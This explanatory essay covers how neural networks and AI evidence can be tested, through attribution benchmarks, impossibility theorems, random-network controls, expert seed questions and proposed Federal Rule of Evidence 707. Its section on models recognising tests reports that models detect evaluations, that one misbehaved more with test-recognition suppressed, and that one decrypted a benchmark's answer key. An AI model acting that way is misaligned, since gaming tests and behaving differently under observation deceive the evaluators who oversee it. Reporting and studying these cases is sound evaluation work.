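The benchmark also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements attribution, which would be hard to notice on ordinary data.

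Even complete knowledge of a network doesn't settle which attribution is right. One of the benchmark's networks computes OR, and leave-one-out and the Shapley value give different attributions for it, each correct by its own definition. A benchmark that accepts only one answer therefore partly tests whether a method uses the same definition as the benchmark.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explicitly define the right answer as the leave-one-out effect in the trained network. They start from FunnyBirds, an existing set of artificial pictures of birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. Its training pictures include birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings is not off-distribution. They turn the pictures into silhouettes, and then make time series that trace each silhouette's outline. A third dataset is a table with three inputs.

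Because the answers come from the trained network, they are valid even if the network classifies badly. The time-series model had an F1 score of only 0.63, a measure that combines precision and recall. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine attribution methods and found significant limitations.

However, this definition gives no credit to interchangeable parts. The test in the table lowers an input by only one of 100 levels, which measures little more than the slope. In the saturated income network, this would lower the output for an applicant at the top of the scale by about 0.0003, while removing the income entirely lowers it by 0.995. An attribution method that measures full removal could therefore score badly on this test without being wrong.

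Some recent benchmarks still take their answers from the data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) simulates tables with 20 inputs, five or six of them informative, and calculates the true attributions from the rule behind the labels. It scores only the cases the network classifies correctly, which are 84% to 92% of the test cases. This helps, but a network can classify a case correctly for a reason other than the planted one.

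Planted edits can also test attributions inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by a known edit and checks whether SHAP ranks the affected internal features above randomly chosen ones. SHAP did so 79% of the time for insertions but only 52% for removals. Random guessing would give 50%.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

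Failures like these might come from a badly designed method or an unlucky choice of network. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some questions a whole family of methods can't be relied on. Their theorems, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, apply to any method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline: Σ Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)], where Φ_j is the attribution of input j. The baseline can be a whole dataset or a single input.
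- **Linearity.** If the network only adds up separate functions of its inputs, f(x) = Σ f_j(x_j), then input j gets the same attribution as it would if f_j were the whole network.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The questions are about what happens when one input changes moderately and the others stay the same. Examples are whether a higher income would raise or lower a particular applicant's score, and whether the output responds at all to a watermark on an X-ray.

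One input is enough to show the problem. Suppose an applicant has an income of 5 and the baseline is an income of 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(5) − f(0). Here are four networks, with straight lines between the points:

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 4 | Score at 5 | Score at 6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
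| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Income has an attribution of 0.5 in networks A, B and C, but a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score in A, lower it in B and leave it unchanged in C. Network D behaves exactly like A for incomes between 4 and 6, but income has a different attribution in D because the two networks differ at an income of 0, far from this applicant's income.

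The general proof works in much the same way. With several inputs, linearity reduces the problem to a function of one input. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near x, then change the function further away until the attribution takes whatever value they want. The model class must include the resulting functions. Large enough ReLU networks do, since they can compute any continuous piecewise linear function.

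Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let specificity be the chance of recognising a rising network, and sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each in the worst case. For any way of reading the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin without looking at the network gives ½ for both, which meets this limit, so no rule for reading these attributions can guarantee anything better.

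Network B may be a worst case that trained networks rarely resemble, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average over simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2 and x = 1, with baseline inputs that average 0 and whose squares average 0.6. The slope, 2a − 1, is positive when a is above 0.5, but the attribution, 0.4a − 1, is positive only when a is above 2.5, so their signs disagree for about 30% of the models.

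They state that the share is between 25% and 50% whenever the baseline average of xⁿ is between ½ and 1. This seems to hold only if the inputs also average 0. With a single baseline of 0.8 and n = 2, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.

Their experiments answer the objection better. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets (five of tables, three of images) and asked both kinds of question about 20 examples per dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

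*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when inputs are collinear, no ranking of their importance can at once be faithful to each model, stable from one trained model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. If two inputs are near copies, the network may rely on the first after one training run and on the second after another. A ranking that is faithful to both networks has to change between them, so it isn't stable. Averaging over many trained models makes the ranking stable, but it then no longer shows which of the two inputs matters more.

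### Stating the question and running the network

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to state the question exactly, then run the network enough times to answer it. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε when one input moves by up to δ, and knows that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. The examiner tries n random values in that range and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output. If the network ignores the input, this never gives a false alarm. If there is a dependence, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of finding it as

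1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, the term in brackets is 0.6, so five runs give a 92% chance.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. A watermark of ten pixels would take an estimated 20,000 runs for a chance of success above 90%. Many practical questions are much narrower. For example, the applicant in the table needs only one extra run to find out whether an income of 6 would help.

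### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the many spots tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have a similar problem. It cites 2018 work in which attribution maps could still look plausible after researchers had randomised the network's weights.

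They propose comparing every finding with what the same method finds in random networks:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and compute a score T for how well the explanation fits.
2. Replace the weights with random ones, apply the method again and compute the score. Do this B times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With B = 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, so a finding is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if it beats all twenty random networks.

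Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes of BERT, an early language model. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's internal activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't significantly beat probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on random versions only in the middle layers.

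They didn't test attribution methods this way, and choosing a score for those methods takes more care. One score they suggest is the correlation between the attributions and the actual effects of edits. A perfect attribution method would score 1 on the trained network and on every random network, because random networks also respond to their inputs. The p-value would then be 1, so the perfect method would fail the test.

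A planted signal gives a more useful score. If an examiner trains a network that has to use a watermark, the share of attribution on the watermark should be much higher than in random networks given the same pictures. If it isn't, the attribution map may be highlighting the watermark only because it has sharp edges.

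## How questioning a network compares with questioning a witness

A lawyer questioning a witness often knows some of the answers already. Suppose a witness says that a blue van left a car park at nine in the evening. The lawyer, who has checked the weather records, asks whether it was raining. A correct answer is a small reason to believe the rest of the account, and a wrong one is a reason to doubt it. The lawyer may then change one detail to find out what the account depends on, for example by asking whether the witness would still have called the van blue if the street lamp had been off.

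These moves have counterparts among test inputs:

| With a witness | With a network |
|---|---|
| Ask about the rain, which the lawyer has checked | Known-answer question, such as a loan application that the bank's policy clearly approves |
| Change one detail and see whether the answer changes | Perturbation, such as removing the income |
| Ask the same thing in other words | Control edit, such as a paraphrase |
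| Suggest an answer and see whether the witness adopts it | Planted hint |

Changing a detail works much better with a network than with a witness. A lawyer who asks what the witness would have seen with the lamp off gets only an opinion, because nobody can repeat the evening that way. An examiner who darkens a photograph and reruns an image classifier gets its actual output for the darker picture. Asking a language model what changed its answer is more like the lawyer's question, and tests with planted hints show that the model's reply can leave out the real cause.

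Known-answer questions don't have this advantage. An examiner questioning a witness or a network has to use the answers that someone can check to judge the ones that nobody can.

### Seed questions

The closest formal version of this argument is a method for weighting experts that the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It is meant for problems such as the safety of a dam, where data are scarce and experts disagree. Before using their estimates, an analyst asks them "seed questions" about other quantities in the same field. The analyst knows the true values of these quantities, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.

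For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities pᵢ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If sᵢ is the share of the N true values that land in interval i, the expert's calibration is

P(χ² ≥ 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)),

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly by chance. It is 1 if the shares match the probabilities exactly.

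Very wide ranges can make an expert well calibrated but useless, so a second score rewards narrow ones. If interval i covers a fraction rᵢ of the plausible range, the expert's informativeness for that quantity is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

which the analyst averages over all the seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness. Experts whose calibration is below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

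In the following invented example, three experts answer the same 20 seed questions, each with a plausible range of 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same three numbers for every question, and there is no cutoff.

| Expert | Numbers given | True values in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 65% |
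| B | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 35% |
| C | 45, 50, 55 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | under 0.1% |

C's ranges are the narrowest, but only 10 in 20 contain the true value, when about 18 should. C therefore has almost no influence, even though it is nearly eight times as informative as A. B is somewhat overconfident but still gets a third of the weight.

The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. A gives the same answer to every question, so A can be perfectly calibrated by knowing only how the true values are spread overall, without knowing anything about any particular quantity.

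Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested whether the weights carry over to new questions. They calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 studies, then scored the weighted estimates on the rest by multiplying calibration by informativeness. The weighted estimates scored higher than an equally weighted average in 26 of the studies. This is good evidence that the weights carry over to other seed questions, but weaker evidence about the questions the experts were hired to answer, because those may be harder or different in kind.

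An analyst could use the same scores to compare language models by asking each one for three numbers per quantity. The seed questions would need more care, because a language model may have read an obscure measurement during training that an expert is unlikely to have memorised. The safest seeds are quantities that nobody had measured or published when training ended.

### Repeating the question

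People remember earlier questions, and a question can alter their memory of the event. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked another 50 the same question with "hit" instead. A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. The film had shown none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group remembered seeing some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer needed separate groups because hearing one version of the question could affect a student's answer to the other.

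A trained network with fixed weights keeps no trace of earlier runs, so an examiner can give it two wordings of a question thousands of times, in any order. If a language model gives some answer 30% of the time, 1,000 runs will estimate this rate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The examiner has to start a new conversation for each run, because earlier questions and answers would otherwise be part of the input. Some chatbots also store notes about a user between conversations, and the examiner has to switch this off.

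A repeated answer is weaker evidence of truth when it comes from a network than when it comes from a witness. A witness who gives the same detailed account months apart has either remembered it or rehearsed it, so the consistency is some evidence that the account is true. A network that picks its output without randomness will give the same answer to the same input every time, even if the answer is false, so ten thousand identical answers are no more evidence than one.

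An examiner can also give a network impossible inputs, such as a record of a pregnant man or a photograph with a grey square over a dog's face. A sensible witness would object to a question about a pregnant man, and a language model may too. But a network that outputs a score returns one even when the input is unlike its training data, and that score looks like any other.

### From known answers to unknown ones

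Suppose a network answers 300 known-answer questions and gets them all right. If the questions are a random sample of those it will meet in use, its true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. (With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.)

The calculation depends on how the test questions were sampled. Suppose that one in five real questions is of a kind missing from the test, and that the network gets half of those wrong. Its error rate in use is then at least 10%, and adding more questions of the kinds already tested won't reveal the problem. Similarly, someone who tested Enformer, the DNA network, only on differences between genes would have missed its failure to predict differences between people.

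Lawyers face the same difficulty, since a witness who is right about the rain may still be wrong about the van. But they know a good deal about which abilities go together in people. Someone who could see the rain could probably see a van, and someone with poor eyesight will have trouble seeing many different objects. This kind of inference is much less safe with networks. The language model that changed 14% of its diagnoses when a sentence was paraphrased did so even though it could answer questions that few people without medical training could answer.

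The examiner also has to think of the right question. A witness may mention a second van without being asked, but a network only returns an output for the input it receives. If an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital tag, an examiner who tests only untagged X-rays won't see the tag's effect. Random testing is more likely to find common faults than rare ones. If 1 in 10,000 inputs triggers a fault, a test of 1,000 random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time.

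CHIVE, a system that searches ordinary conversations for odd behaviour, reduces the need to guess, but it can miss behaviour that is rare or that its screening model doesn't flag as odd.

### When a model recognises the test

A witness in court knows that the questions are a test and may answer more carefully than usual. The heart-attack network couldn't adjust its answers for a test in this way, because its output depended only on the 20 findings in the record. A test record identical to a real patient's would produce the same output. Any network with fixed weights gives the same output for identical inputs, apart from any randomness in choosing the output. A network can therefore treat a test differently from real use only if it can detect a difference in the inputs. Tests of language models often contain such differences, since test questions tend to be tidier than real requests and invented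 emergencies can look staged.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to rate how likely each was to come from a test. The score is the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher rating than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed a model using tools to carry out a task than when it showed an ordinary chat.

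This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has evidence on both points. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote unprompted that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to recognising a possible test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The 13% figure probably underestimates how often the model recognised that it might be in a test, because written reasoning often leaves out things that influence an answer.

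In 2026, Anthropic reported a case that resembles a witness finding the lawyer's notes. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 difficult questions that require searching the web. On two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the question came from a test, worked out which test, and decrypted the answer key. Two cases are too few to change the overall score much, but a correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model can find information.

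Researchers have also built models that behave differently on test inputs than in ordinary use.

A model that recognises when it is being tested can greatly distort the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. The examiner will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%, and asking more questions of the same kind will only make that wrong figure more precise. Test inputs taken from real use are harder to recognise, but nobody knows the right answers to most of them beforehand, so the examiner loses much of the benefit of known-answer questions.

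### Can a lawyer cross-examine a machine?

US courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that it is true, partly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. A face-recognition match offered as evidence raises a similar problem, since the technician who ran the program may not know how it works.

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that some machine output is a claim whose value depends on the machine's credibility, much as the value of testimony depends on the witness's. A machine can't lie under oath or forget, but its designers may have made mistakes, its operator may have entered the wrong data, and its analysis may not suit the case. Roth thought the other side could look for such problems without cross-examination in court, by getting access to the machine before trial,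 testing it on different inputs and seeing its earlier outputs.

Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn think courts look for a human stand-in to question when they should be testing the process that produced the evidence, as Entman (2019) reports in *How to cross-examine a machine in court*. For example, an analyst at a commercial laboratory is unlikely to remember one sample among many, so questioning that analyst reveals little about whether the result is right. The laboratory's general procedure is what matters. Cheng and Nunn also criticise courts for accepting business records, such as a shop's electronic receipts, without live testimony while giving the other side no real chance to check the software for bugs.

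Gless (2020), in *AI in the Courtroom*, argues that courts should vet AI evidence as they would a witness, because the system makes its own assessment of a person. Her main example is a car that monitors its driver for drowsiness. After an accident, the car's assessment could be used as evidence against the driver, although the manufacturer designed the system for safety, not for use in court.

The thorough vetting Gless has in mind differs from cross-examination because it takes repeated trial runs, experiments with the machine and a detailed record of all the results, which is more than a lawyer can do in an afternoon in court. A court-appointed expert, as in Germany, could do this work before the trial and share the results with both sides. But the German system gives the defence few ways to challenge such evidence, and the US system has few ways to bring in tests carried out elsewhere.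 She therefore proposes combining the two, with testing outside the courtroom and a chance for each side to contest it.

These proposals all require someone to test the system, but they differ on what to test. Checking the general process works well for a laboratory that treats every sample alike. A network also applies the same weights to every input, but its accuracy can vary greatly from one kind of input to another. A face-recognition program that is 99% accurate on passport photographs may be much worse on dark footage from a car park. The most relevant test of a disputed match from that footage would use images of known people from the same camera at the same hour. The examiner could also rerun the program on the disputed image with small changes to the brightness or cropping, to see whether it still finds the same match.

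### Proposed Rule 707

In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires a judge to check that an expert's testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, properly applied to the case. An expert who relies on AI has to meet this standard. It is unclear whether the rule covers AI output offered without an expert, for example through a technician who only ran the system.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply Rule 702's standards to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

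The comments were mixed. The Justice Department argued that existing rules already covered such evidence. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that a rule on "machine-generated evidence" would catch routine items such as location data and surveillance footage. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" as a more precise term. Others warned that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert, but Roth replied that they could already do so. In the committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* packet (2026), one commenter objected to any use of the language of human expertise and asked for standards written for machines and models.

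In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the draft but did not recommend adopting it. The new version replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

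The committee's report states that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined". This is true of a printout, and of any system that the other side can't run. But someone with access to the system can do some things that no cross-examiner can, such as changing one detail of the input and getting a fresh answer. The committee partly recognises this in its explanatory note, where it tells judges to consider whether anyone can reproduce the output, whether independent evaluators have access to the system, and whether its developers or others have validated it in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. Seed questions have to meet this last condition too. The committee also suggests that a party might challenge the output by pointing to the system's earlier inconsistencies, as a lawyer does with a witness.

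If a system identifies a suspect in one image but not in a nearly identical one, a jury could fairly conclude that it is unreliable, provided the difference between the images shouldn't matter. The conclusion would be unfair if the second image hid the suspect's face. The lawyer would need a control edit, a change that shouldn't affect the identification, to show how much the output changes for no good reason.

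Under the note, testing can sometimes make up for a lack of explanation. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, judges should usually find that its reliability hasn't been established. But an expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing through validation studies that its error rate is low. This seems reasonable if the studies used inputs like those in the case. A low average error rate wouldn't help a defendant whose image was of a kind the studies left out.

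Rule 707 was still not in force in early November 2026. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), published in August, listed two other evidence rules but not Rule 707. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026), published on 3 November, described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules. If they shelve it, judges will have to decide under the existing rules how much testing to require of AI output that is offered without an expert.
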